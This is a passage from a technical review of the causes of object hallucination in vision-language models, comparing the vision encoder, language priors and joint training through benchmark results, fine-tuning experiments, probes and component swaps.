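The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite ways. It averaged 0.158 for photographs with ten right answers and −0.122 for the others, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign of inaccurate perception.

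The gap is large, but it is between photographs rather than between individual answers. A model is more likely to make at least one error in ten questions about a crowded kitchen than in ten about a lone giraffe, and a one-sentence caption covers less of the kitchen. Crowding could therefore lower the similarity and raise the number of errors, even if neither causes the other. A low similarity also does not locate the fault, because the mismatch could arise in the encoder, the projector or the text vector.

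The same researchers also mapped which parts of the image influenced each answer, using Smooth Grad-CAM, which works backwards from the answer's scores to produce a heat map. They measured the spread of the heat with normalised entropy, which is 0 when all the heat falls on one region and 1 when it covers the image evenly. When the object was present, entropy was 5.1 per cent higher for wrong answers than for right ones, so the model had focused less on the object. When the object was absent, entropy was 6.2 per cent lower for wrong answers, because the heat had gathered on an irrelevant region.

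A model that mistakes a shadow for a chair would produce this second pattern, but a model whose backbone predicts a chair and gives extra weight to the space beside the table might produce it too. The heat map can't distinguish the two because it is calculated backward from the answer through the backbone.

### Making vision worse or better

Interventions are stronger evidence than correlations. Xu and colleagues changed the quality of LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual input and measured the model's average accuracy over POPE's three sets of questions.

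| Change | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.2% |
| Noise added to the image | 73.9% |
| Image reduced to 112 by 112 pixels | 75.1% |
| Weaker encoder (CLIP ViT-B/16) | 82.2% |
| Stronger encoder (SigLIP-SO400M) | 86.4% |

Worse vision clearly causes errors, but that does not tell us how many of the unaltered model's errors come from vision. Switching to SigLIP, a stronger encoder, gives a better estimate. It cut the error rate from 15.8 to 13.6 per cent, which removes about one error in seven. The true share could be higher, because SigLIP makes mistakes too. It could also be lower, because some of the improvement may have come from extra training. A new encoder needs a retrained projector, and Xu and colleagues do not report how they trained it or whether they also trained the backbone further.

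The losses from noise and shrinking also fit the language-prior view, since a backbone that receives a poor image has to rely more on its prior. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, tested this with pictures that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They recorded how often a model scored the answer shown in the image above the expected one. In the seven tests that blurred the image at the size the model receives, the strongest blur lowered that share by 20 to 48 percentage points, whether the prior was weak or strong. In such cases, the prior supplies the wrong answer because the model sees the image poorly, so which of the two to call the source is partly a matter of convention.

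### Adversarial contrastive fine-tuning

If misperception causes hallucination, training a model to perceive better should make it hallucinate less. Xu and colleagues built a training method for this called adversarial contrastive fine-tuning (ACFT). It starts by making images that the model gets wrong. Suppose LLaVA correctly reports a truck in a photograph. An algorithm adjusts the pixels over 100 steps to make the wrong answer more probable, changing no colour value by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The photograph still shows a truck, but LLaVA now answers that there isn't one.

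The original and the altered image form a pair that differs only in what misled the model. Training then draws the vector for the matching text towards the original and away from the altered copy, by minimising

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) ÷ ( exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s⁻/τ) ) ]

Here s⁺ is the text's similarity to the original, s⁻ is its similarity to the altered copy, and τ is 0.05. The loss is 0.69 when s⁺ and s⁻ are equal and falls to 0.13 when s⁺ is higher by 0.1. A second term preserves the model's ability to write answers. The training set had 3,000 altered images and 3,000 ordinary samples.

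ACFT raised LLaVA's average POPE accuracy from 84.2 to 88.1 per cent and improved two other models. The published precision and recall also show which errors changed. These are the approximate counts for the 3,000 adversarial questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Invented objects | Missed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 77.9% → 84.1% | 530 → 340 | 130 → 140 |
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 70.0% → 77.1% | 580 → 250 | 310 → 440 |
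| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.4% → 87.7% | 70 → 150 | 330 → 220 |

LLaVA invented far fewer objects than before and overlooked almost no more. Qwen2.5-VL, the most recent of the three, invented about twice as many objects as before but overlooked fewer. This counts as an improvement only because Xu and colleagues treat overlooked objects as hallucinations too. The effect on free descriptions was slight. The share of LLaVA's captions with an invented object fell from 50.8 to 49.4 per cent.

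To check that the gain came from vision, they replaced the altered images with false captions written by GPT-5.5. Average accuracy was then only 84.9 per cent. But the algorithm had tailored the altered images to LLaVA's weaknesses, whereas GPT-5.5's captions were generic, so the two conditions differed in more than the use of images or text. ACFT also updates the backbone and the projector along with the encoder, and the backbone's learning rate was 20 times the encoder's. Much of the improvement may therefore come from changes in how the backbone processes visual tokens.

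Researchers who tuned the vision encoder and the language model separately got conflicting results. *Position* (2025), which argues that models should not finish perceiving before they start to reason, reports substantial gains for Qwen2.5-VL-7B only when training updated the encoder. Those gains did not carry over to tasks in other visual styles. In *The Percept-V Challenge* (2025), a test of simple perception, most of the gain came from tuning the language model, followed by the encoder. If training one part helps, that is only weak evidence that the fault was in that part, because a language model can learn to make better use of poor vectors from the encoder.

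### Humanity's First Exam

The evidence so far comes mostly from small models and largely from questions about whether an object is present. A test of the leading models points to vision as the source of a wider range of errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, 316 of them with images. One of these is how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them.

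The test has 136 original questions, each with three variants that keep the task but change details such as names or layout. At least three of four people had solved each original. For every question, including the variants, at least one model had answered wrongly at least once while the researchers were writing the test. The scores therefore measure how models perform on known weak spots rather than in everyday use.

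Each of 18 models answered every question six times. Ordinary accuracy is the share of right answers. The stricter measure is the probability that 16 answers, four drawn from the six for each question in a family, are all right:

family score = ∏ C(cⱼ, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

Here cⱼ is the number of right answers to question j, and C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. Suppose a model answers four questions six times each and makes only one mistake, on the fourth question. Its ordinary accuracy is 23/24, or 96 per cent. For the fourth question, C(5, 4) ÷ C(6, 4) is 5/15, so the mistake lowers the family score from 100 per cent to 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3, or 33 per cent.

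The top five models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent on the family measure. Images accounted for much of the shortfall. The nine best models scored 83 to 97 per cent on families without images and 64 to 89 per cent on families with them.

Extra reasoning helped little on visual tasks. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score rose from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent on visual ones. Averaged over all 18 models, the gain was 29.7 points for logical deduction and 1.9 for counting objects. These results are consistent with the encoder losing necessary detail, which reasoning cannot restore.

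However, reasoning can also give a prior more influence. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on images of rare but real situations that conflicted with the answer it gave without a picture. The model kept its text-only answer 42.7 per cent of the time, and 47.7 per cent when prompted to reason step by step. A failure to benefit from reasoning is therefore consistent with both explanations.

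### What the error labels separate

Kelly and colleagues attribute 73 per cent of wrong answers to visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions and paths make up 31 per cent of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23 per cent. In an earlier and much smaller count, *Perception-R1* (2025) traced similar shares to perception errors: 72 per cent of 50 failures by Qwen2-VL-7B on one visual mathematics test and 68 per cent of 25 on another.

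A language model, Claude Fable 5.2, assigned the labels in *Humanity's First Exam*. For each question that a model failed, it read one of that model's wrong responses with the question, the reference answer and any image, and chose a main cause. A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, chose the same cause in 84 per cent of cases, and its labels gave a visual share of 72 per cent. The labels are therefore fairly consistent, although no human annotators validated them.

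The analysis only partly separates misperception from answering by expectation. In 8 per cent of wrong answers, it finds that the model answered the familiar version of a question and ignored a changed detail. The example given is a well-known riddle with an altered condition, where the response shows that the model answered the original riddle. A wrong answer about an image doesn't reveal its cause in this way. If a picture shows a dog with five legs and the model answers "four", the judge marks the count wrong whether the encoder missed a leg or the backbone supplied the usual number. Running the failed questions again without their images would have helped to tell these causes apart, but Kelly and colleagues did not do this.

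The counting errors do favour misperception, since 173 of the 303 were off by one or had a single wrong element. People make the same kind of mistake when counting a cluttered group, whereas a guess based on a prior would be that close only by chance. The five-legged dog is an exception because the usual number of legs is one less than the right answer, but few of the things the test asks about, such as mugs in a picture, have a usual number.

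### HumanSightBench

In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out other causes of failure before testing any model. Their 2,876 questions cover 21 abilities, including counting, tracing lines and reading text. Each question had to be clear, have a single answer and be answerable from the image alone. Three adults had to solve it independently within 60 seconds. The researchers also removed questions that could be answered from the text, then those that were too easy for current models.

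A model passes a question if any of its three attempts is right. Even with this lenient scoring, the best of the eight models, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 65.6 per cent of the questions. Qwen-3.8-Max passed 63.9 per cent, and the weakest model, GLM-4.6V, passed 24.0 per cent. On the 131 counting questions, no model passed more than 27.5 per cent. Some models received resized images while people could zoom in on the originals, so lost resolution may explain part of the gap between models and people.

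The answers to one counting question suggest a failure that no fixed expectation would produce. The task was to count the rings that match the colour of a marked one, and the correct answer is 106. GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121 in its three attempts, and Kimi K2.6 answered 20, 18 and 16.

Another example suggests that the language model can be the source. A speech bubble contains the misspelled word "cirto", and four models read it as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", in all three attempts. Su and colleagues call this prior substitution, and state that their checks do not isolate perception as the cause of errors. The check for text-only answers may even favour such questions, because it removes a question when the model's prior gives the right answer but keeps it when the prior gives the wrong one.

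### When a prior fills the gap

The main reply from those who blame the language model is that a model can fail a perception question because it answered from a prior. Ma and colleagues give a similar case, in which a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum and most leading models report 114, the arithmetically correct result. Both this and "Grito" look like reading errors if judged by the output alone.

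In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) tested whether visual evidence is missing from inside the model when it answers wrongly. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect an object and its colour, material or shape in the model's internal states. They estimate that the evidence for the right answer was present but unused in 84.4 per cent of a LLaVA model's errors and 70.0 per cent of a Qwen model's. After allowing for the probes' own mistakes, they give lower bounds of 77.5 and 61.0 per cent. If these figures are right, missing visual information explains well under half of the errors on such questions.

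Asking the model directly gives less secure evidence. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on sentences such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach", paired with a scene in which women play soccer and men play volleyball. Fang and colleagues selected cases where the model chose a wrong word without the image and kept it when shown the image, then asked it simple questions about the picture. When asked whether the right activity or object was present, four models correctly answered yes in 64 to 93 per cent of these cases, which suggests that they had seen it. But when the question named the wrong one, as in "Are the women playing volleyball?", they correctly answered no only 16 to 30 per cent of the time. A general tendency to answer yes could produce both results.

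The probe results are harder to dismiss, but they concern the attributes of a single object. Most of the errors in *Humanity's First Exam* involved positions, paths and counts, which require the model to tell many objects apart. A VLM could encode a mug's colour without using it, and still fail to encode how many mugs there are.

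## The view that training the two together is the source

Veikherman and colleagues estimated that in most errors about an object's colour, material or shape, the model had the right visual evidence. One explanation for the wrong answers is that the encoder and the language model are both adequate, but the training that joins them does too little to make answers depend on the image. The fault would then lie in the image-text data or in the objective that scores the model's answers during training.

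### Language priors before large language models

Visual question answering systems had language priors before anyone built them on large language models. The systems of 2016 to 2018 relied heavily on the wording of the question, even though they had no large pretrained language model to inherit priors from. They typically joined an image network to a small recurrent network that read the question, and a classifier then picked one of the few thousand most frequent answers.

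*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) found that VQA, a widely used collection of questions about COCO photographs, encouraged models to ignore the image. Many of the answers could be guessed from the question alone. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41 per cent of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39 per cent of those that began "How many". The people who wrote the questions could see the photographs, so they asked about a clock tower only when there was one. As a result, answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" was right 87 per cent of the time.

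Goyal and colleagues built a more balanced dataset by giving each question a second photograph. Crowd workers looked at 24 similar pictures and chose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that ignores the image will get at least one answer in each pair wrong. MCB, the system that had won the 2016 VQA challenge, scored 60.4 per cent on the original data and 54.2 per cent on the balanced data. Retraining it on a balanced set of the original size, with nothing else changed, raised its balanced-data score to 56.1 per cent, and a set about twice as large raised it to 59.1. A model given only the question gained almost nothing from the same-sized balanced set, so MCB had probably learned to make better use of the images.

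Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) introduced a harder test in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*. They re-split the VQA data so that the usual answers differed between training and test. For instance, "white" was a common answer to "What colour" questions in training, while "black" was the most common in the test.

| Model | Original VQA | Changed priors |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.2% | 20.2% |
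| Baseline with image | 54.4% | 23.5% |
| SAN, which attends to parts of the image | 55.9% | 26.9% |
| MCB | 61.0% | 34.4% |

The yes-or-no questions provide the clearest evidence. On the original data, giving the baseline model the image raised its accuracy on these questions only from 79.1 to 79.8 per cent. With changed priors, all four models in the table scored between 34 and 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

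However, the drop exaggerates the models' reliance on priors. Agrawal and colleagues assigned each combination of question type and answer to either training or test, so if "black" was the answer to a "What colour is the" question in the test, it was never the answer to such a question in training. A model had to learn the word from other types of question and apply it to this one, which is harder than ignoring a prior. The balanced pairs do not have this problem, and the drop there was much smaller.

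Training on images and questions can therefore create language priors without a pretrained backbone. This does not establish how much such training adds in a modern VLM, because the backbone brings its own associations.

### What a model loses by ignoring the image

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, offer a general reason why training might leave a model free to ignore images. Standard training lowers the average of

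loss = −log p(answer | question, image)

The lowest average loss that any model can reach is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer A that remains given the question Q and the image V. A model that ignores the image can do no better than H(A | Q), the uncertainty given the question alone. The gap between them is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

This quantity, the conditional mutual information, is the information the image adds once the question is known. It is also the full amount by which the lowest achievable cross-entropy loss rises when a model ignores the image.

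Suppose that "yes" is the right answer to 90 per cent of the questions of some kind, and that the image always settles the matter. A model that reads the image perfectly has a loss of zero. One that ignores it does best by giving "yes" a probability of 0.9 every time, and its average loss is

0.9 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.1) = 0.47 bits

The loss from ignoring the image would be 1 bit if "yes" and "no" were equally common. In the original VQA data, it was at most 0.14 bits for questions that began "Is there a clock", because 98 per cent of them had the answer "yes". More data of the same kind would not increase it. Goyal and colleagues balanced their dataset question by question for the same reason. Evening out the answers across the whole dataset would have left each question as predictable as before.

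How much a model loses by ignoring the image varies widely between datasets. Ahmed and colleagues gave five models the questions from ten datasets with and without the images. On average, the image raised accuracy by 1 percentage point on MedXpertQA, a set of medical exam questions, and by 77 points on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents. Accuracy is only a rough guide to mutual information, but the difference is large.

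The argument shows that when answers are predictable, the loss barely differs between a model that uses the image and one that ignores it. As Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that training produces the model that ignores the image. Training should close even a gap of 0.47 bits unless something prevents it. They suggest that the pretrained backbone prevents it, because it starts out so good at predicting text that little error remains for the visual pathway to correct, and the pathway therefore receives a weak training signal. This makes the language model's existing skill at predicting text part of the cause, so the argument overlaps with the first view more than it appears to.

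### Why training never covers a missing image

The argument also covers mirages, which are confident answers given when the image is missing or unrelated to the question. Image-text training data pair each question with the picture it is about. The loss is an average over those pairs, so it does not depend on how the model responds to a blank or unrelated picture. Two models that behave identically on the training data would have equal losses, even if one asks for a missing picture and the other describes an X-ray that does not exist.

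The model must still produce some output. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that it behaves as though it averaged over the pictures that usually accompany such a question:

p(a | q, no image) = ∫ p(a | q, v) · p̂(v | q) dv

Here p̂(v | q) is the probability the model implicitly assigns to image v given only the question q. If one kind of image has most of this probability, the answer will describe that kind. Given an all-black image and the question "Where is the colon most prominent from this view?", Qwen2.5-VL-7B placed the colon in the upper right quadrant. The absence of supervision follows directly from how the data are built, but the formula is a hypothesis about how models fill that gap.

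The text-only conversations in LLaVA-1.5's tuning mixture do not fill this gap, because they train the model to answer without a picture but not to recognize when a picture is missing.

### Training a model to decline

The remedy is to add the missing cases to the training data. Ahmed and colleagues' method, TIDE, does this in two stages. The first trains only the projector, to match each question with its own image rather than with four others. The second trains small sets of weights added to the language model. It uses 3,000 questions, each in four versions: with the right image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from a different field. The model is trained to give the usual answer to the first version and to refuse to answer the other three.

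They tested ten VLMs, some trained several times from different random starting points, on 1,000 further questions. Between 45.0 and 88.2 per cent of the responses to black or wrong images were mirages before training, compared with 2.9 to 18.1 per cent afterwards. GPT-5.5 judged the responses with the help of captions, and a comparison with human labels suggests that it overcounted mirages both before and after training.

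The training also made the model refuse more valid images. Over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the refusal rate on these images ranged from 3.5 to 25.0 per cent, against 2.6 per cent for the original model. The mirage rate on black images fell from 73.9 to 0.4 per cent on average, but on wrong images from the same field it fell only from 37.5 to 24.4 per cent. A model can refuse a black square without comparing it with the question, but to refuse a chest X-ray because the question concerns a different one, it has to compare the details of the image with the question.

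Ahmed and colleagues also prove a theorem about a loss that would rule out models that ignore the image. It compares the right image v₀ with several wrong ones for the same question and answer, and simplifies to

loss = −log [ p(a | q, v₀) ÷ Σₖ p(a | q, vₖ) ]

The sum runs over all K images, including the right one. A model that ignores images gives the answer the same probability for each of them, so its loss is always log K. Using the image can lower this loss whenever the image carries information about the answer.

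TIDE does not use this loss. Its first stage compares a vector for the question with a vector for each image and does not use the answer. When Ahmed and colleagues trained the projector on the theorem's own loss in a preliminary study, the mirage rate fell only from 75.9 to 71.8 per cent, as scored by a stricter judge. The first stage alone raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate from 45.0 to 72.6 per cent. In one run on development data, the rate was 6.1 per cent with the second stage alone and 6.0 per cent with both stages. Nearly all of the benefit therefore seems to come from showing the model missing and wrong images, which supports the point about unsupervised inputs but gives little support to the mutual-information argument.

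A further experiment varied the examples used in the second stage. Each row below is a separate training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Training examples | Mirages | Valid images refused | Accuracy on valid images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7% | 1.6% | 49.0% |
| Valid images only | 96.4% | 0.0% | 56.2% |
| Valid images, some with unanswerable questions | 77.3% | 0.4% | 56.8% |
| Valid, black and wrong images | 6.1% | 22.2% | 51.8% |

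The second row is the most direct evidence that ordinary image training can produce the fault. Brief tuning on valid images alone more than doubled the mirage rate. But accuracy on valid images also rose, which would be odd if the model had learned to neglect images in general. It may instead have learned to give short, direct answers whatever the input. Without any training, an instruction to answer directly raised the original model's mirage rate from 44.7 to 89.9 per cent.

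Mirages may also have a different cause from invented objects in real photographs. On HallusionBench, which uses paired questions to test whether answers depend on the image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 56.2 per cent before TIDE and 56.7 per cent after it, a difference within sampling error. If both errors occurred because the model makes too little use of the image, TIDE should have raised this score as well as removing most mirages.

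### Gains from text during tuning

Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, looked for neglect of the image while training was under way. They took the correct answers in the tuning data and tracked how much more probable each became, with and without the image:

gain with image = log p(answer | question, image) − log p₀(answer | question, image)

gain without image = log p(answer | question) − log p₀(answer | question)

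Here p₀ is the model before that stage of training. During LLaVA-1.5-7B's instruction tuning, the two gains rose along nearly identical curves. Chen and Li conclude that the improvement came from text and that tuning creates language bias.

Equal gains show only that tuning left the image's contribution unchanged. Suppose tuning raises an answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.10 with the image and from 0.001 to 0.01 without it. Both gains are tenfold, and the image makes the answer ten times as probable before tuning and after it. Learning the expected length and phrasing of an answer would raise the two probabilities in this way.

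The result for preference training is stronger. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which people or another model preferred. With RLHF-V, a set of 5,700 such pairs, the preferred answers gained more without the image than with it, so the image's contribution shrank. But in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a more recent model, the gain with the image was more clearly the larger of the two.

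Freezing the vision encoder in another model, LLaVA-NeXT-3B, hardly changed the curves, which suggests that changes to the encoder during tuning are not responsible. But the measure cannot detect an inherited prior, because it compares the model with its own earlier state and so starts at zero however strong the backbone's priors are. Chen and Li describe language bias as minimal before instruction tuning and support this with a sample description of one photograph.

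Their remedy for instruction tuning is a penalty proportional to the size of the gain without the image. This keeps the model's text-only answers close to where they were before tuning, so it should leave inherited priors in place and limit new ones. Annotators counted 155 errors in the original LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions of 100 photographs and 121 in the slightly longer descriptions from the model trained with the penalty, so at least some of the errors appear to come from tuning. A matching penalty during preference training cut the count from 137 to 83, but it pushes the text-only probabilities down and so could also weaken inherited priors.

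The instruction-tuning penalty had a smaller effect in automated tests. In one test, the share of responses with an invented object fell from 54.7 to 52.2 per cent. The data mattered at least as much as the objective. When Chen and Li added 160,000 human-curated captions to the tuning mixture, LLaVA's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench fell from 59 to 52 per cent. Adding the penalty then lowered it to 48 per cent.

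### Image vectors that resemble text too closely

Joint training could also damage the visual information on its way into the backbone. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, argue that joint training makes the image vectors too much like text. They found the directions along which the vectors of words in a large set of captions vary most. The leading directions were nearly the same for different collections of captions, so they probably reflect general statistics of language rather than the content of particular pictures. In the early and middle layers of the backbone, the image vectors lay largely along these directions.

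The proposed correction removes the leading directions from each image vector v:

new v = v − Σᵢ ((v − m) · kᵢ) kᵢ

Here m is the average text vector and the kᵢ are the leading text directions, each of length 1. If m is zero, v is (3, 1, 2) and the only direction to remove is (1, 0, 0), the new vector is (0, 1, 2).

Without retraining, this cut the share of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's captions that included an invented object from 35.2 to 29.8 per cent, and the captions named slightly more of the real objects. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share fell from 52.8 to 45.6 per cent, but the share of real objects that the captions named also fell, from 77.9 to 75.1 per cent. Accuracy on POPE rose by about one point for each model.

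Saini and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to recognise 80 types of object from the image vectors, and these did better at every layer once the text directions had been removed. Removing part of a vector cannot add information to it, so the details must already have been there in a form that was harder for the classifiers to use.

Some alignment is unavoidable, because the backbone compares tokens by multiplying their vectors, and this works only if words and image patches share a common space. Over-alignment is therefore a fault of the joining step, which exists because the language model came first. In *Towards Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Refining Textual Embeddings*, Agrawal, KV and colleagues (2026) also blame both the joining step and the language model, since visual features are commonly appended to the input of a model that already favours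 text. Their method feeds visual information into the text vectors, which improved results by 9.3 points on MMVP-MLLM and by 3.0 points on POPE's A-OKVQA questions.

### Visual information that is present but unused

All of these accounts predict that a VLM's internal state will contain visual information that its answers do not reflect. Researchers can check this by placing probes, like those Veikherman and colleagues used, at successive points in the model and comparing the results with its answers. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) placed probes after the encoder, after the projector and at the backbone's output, so that they could trace a loss of information to one of the three.

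*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) tested how well the vectors for image patches could be used to outline objects. Performance rose gradually through the first two-thirds of the language model backbone, then dropped steeply. The backbone refines visual information over many layers, so it is hardly ignoring it. The late drop may be harmless, because by then the tokens that produce the answer may already contain the visual information needed.

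*VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that VLMs did much better on visual tasks about things that have names than about things that don't, although probes found enough information inside the model in both cases. The paper proposes that a VLM turns what it sees into a word and then works with the word. It can easily match two shapes once each has a label, but struggles to compare them directly. This tendency might come from training on captions and short answers, which reward naming, or from a backbone that had only processed words.

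Mirages show a similar gap between internal state and output. Ahmed and colleagues trained probes on the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B to tell valid images from black or wrong ones. At layer 24 of 28, the probe scored a valid input higher than an invalid one 83 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. The model's internal state thus partly reflected whether the picture fit the question, but in 44.7 per cent of the invalid cases the model still answered as if the picture fit.

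There is also evidence that joint training teaches the backbone to use images well. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) studied three VLMs with CLIP encoders and blocked some of the attention through which image patches gain context from one another. The language model largely made up for the missing context. This result fits better with a model that uses images well for some purposes and relies on text for others, since a model that neglected images in general would not produce it.

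### Telling joint training apart from inheritance

TIDE's success does not show that image training caused the mirages. Text-only language models also tend to answer whatever they are asked, so TIDE may have removed a habit the backbone already had. Comparing models before and after image training is more informative.

Singh, He and Linzen (2026) made such a comparison in *A failure of Imagination*, though they tested a skill rather than a fault. They wrote short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums, and asked models to count each shape from the code alone. Qwen2.5-VL did no better than the text-only Qwen2.5, and Pixtral did no better than Mistral Nemo, the language model it was built on. Both VLMs did far better when shown the drawing. Probes also found about as much visual structure in the original language models as in the VLMs. Image training apparently left text handling mostly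 unchanged, as it would have to if VLMs inherit their behaviour from their language models.

However, the outcome depended on the training objective. Singh and colleagues then trained a copy of the VLM to take the code for a drawing and reproduce the internal vectors that the original VLM computed when given the drawing itself. Although this training included no counting, the copy became better at counting shapes from code, an ability that the usual question-answering objective had not developed.

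The same approach would work for hallucination. Suppose a VLM adds chairs to pictures of dining tables. The two explanations predict different results:

| Comparison | If the language model is the source | If joint training is the source |
|---|---|---|
| Original language model, with the scene described in words | already favours the chair | shows no such preference |
| Same language model, trained on pictures where tables often lack chairs | the error largely persists | the error becomes rare |
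| Different language model, same image-text data | the error changes with the model | the error stays much the same |

The test for mirages is even simpler. If a prompt refers to a missing picture, and the original language model responds with a request for it while the VLM describes one, image training created the fault.

Real results may not fit any single column. If the backbone supplies the association between tables and chairs and the image-text data fail to correct it, changing either would reduce the error. The comparisons also require access to a model's training data and intermediate versions, which many developers keep private. Chen and Li could not try their instruction-tuning penalty on Qwen2.5-VL for this reason.

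## What happens when one component is replaced

Replacing one part of a VLM while keeping the others is the most direct way to compare the three views. If the errors change, the replaced part contributes to them. A swap does not show how, because a new backbone may have weaker priors or may make better use of the same visual tokens.

### Searching the web for misleading pictures

The most informative swaps are tested on images chosen because they mislead VLMs. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) automatically searches for real images in which a VLM reports an object that is not there.

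Given the object's name, the language model Llama 3.1-70B writes 50 descriptions of scenes where the object often appears, but leaves the object out. For a hummingbird, one such scene is a garden full of red flowers. DASH then looks for matching pictures in ReLAION-5B, an open index of billions of web images.

A second version of the search uses artificial pictures as queries instead of descriptions. An image generator draws each scene, and an optimiser adjusts the generator's inputs to lower

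loss = −log p(yes | image) − log(1 − c(image))

Here p is the probability that the VLM answers yes to "Can you see a hummingbird in this image?", and c is a separate object detector's confidence that the image contains one. The first term is low when the image misleads the VLM into answering yes. The second term keeps the optimiser from producing an image that actually contains a hummingbird.

In both versions, each query retrieves the 20 most similar web pictures, for a total of 1,000 per object. DASH keeps a picture only if the VLM answers yes and the detector's confidence is below 0.1. It then retrieves 50 similar pictures for each one it kept and filters again, which shows whether the error recurs.

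Augustin and colleagues ran the search for 380 kinds of object on three VLMs and found more than 950,000 misleading pictures. PaliGemma, a small VLM from Google, reported a ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, in pictures of mountainsides. The researchers checked by hand 3,800 of the pictures found for PaliGemma. The object was present in 5.2 per cent, and another 7.8 per cent were ambiguous.

Some of the errors seem to depend on words. One VLM reported a beehive in portraits of women, perhaps because "beehive" is also a hairstyle. This error may not come from the language model. CLIP also learned from captions, so its vectors could carry the same double meaning.

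### Three backbones with the same encoder

LLaVA-NeXT, the successor to LLaVA-1.5, comes in versions built on Vicuna, Mistral and Llama 3. According to Augustin and colleagues, the three share an encoder, an architecture and a training procedure. The Llama 3 version was released separately, though, so its training may differ slightly.

The pictures found for PaliGemma give the fairest comparison, because none of the three models was used to find them. On those found through text descriptions, the Vicuna version wrongly reported the object 49 per cent of the time, the Mistral version 31 per cent and the Llama version 26 per cent.

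A model can also do badly on this test by saying yes often. On ordinary pictures that contained the object, the three versions said yes 87, 83 and 81 per cent of the time, which is the same order. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, can separate a model's ability to distinguish the two kinds of picture from its readiness to say yes.

Suppose that each picture gives the model some amount of evidence for the object, and that the model says yes when the evidence passes a threshold. The evidence varies from picture to picture along one bell curve when the object is present and along another when it is absent. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

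d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A hit is a yes answer when the object is present, and a false alarm is a yes answer when it is absent. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. d′ is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), which for Vicuna is 1.126 − (−0.025), or 1.15. A lower threshold for answering yes raises both rates but leaves d′ unchanged.

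| Backbone | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 87% | 49% | 1.15 |
| Mistral | 83% | 31% | 1.45 |
| Llama 3 | 81% | 26% | 1.52 |

The backbones therefore seem to differ in both caution and discrimination. If the Llama version had the same d′ as Vicuna and were only more cautious, its hit rate of 81 per cent would imply a false-alarm rate of 39 per cent. Caution would then explain 10 of the 23 points between the two models' false-alarm rates, and better discrimination the other 13.

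These d′ values mean little in absolute terms because Augustin and colleagues measured hits on standard image collections and false alarms on pictures selected to deceive PaliGemma. Even the ranking could be misleading if PaliGemma shares more weaknesses with one backbone than with another. On the pictures found with artificial queries, d′ is 1.30 for Vicuna, 1.69 for Mistral and 1.65 for Llama. Vicuna is again clearly the worst, but the order of the other two is reversed.

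### Two encoders with the same backbone

To test the effect of the encoder, Augustin and colleagues compared two models that Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues (2024) had trained for *Prismatic VLMs*, a study of design choices. Both use Vicuna as their language model. Averaged over all the sets of DASH pictures, the model with a CLIP encoder wrongly reported the object 60 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for the model with SigLIP.

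Four of the six sets came from searches on LLaVA-NeXT, which uses CLIP, so they might be unfair to the CLIP model. But the gap was about as wide on the pictures found for PaliGemma, which uses SigLIP. The rates there were 60 and 44 per cent with text queries, and 49 and 34 per cent with artificial queries.

The SigLIP model was also more cautious, with a hit rate of 77 per cent against 83 for the CLIP model. On the average figures, d′ is 0.70 with CLIP and 0.92 with SigLIP, and caution alone would explain about half of the difference in false alarms. The SigLIP encoder is also larger, with 400 million parameters against 307 million, so the gap may not be due to how the encoders were trained. Xu and colleagues found a similar kind of gain on POPE with a stronger encoder.

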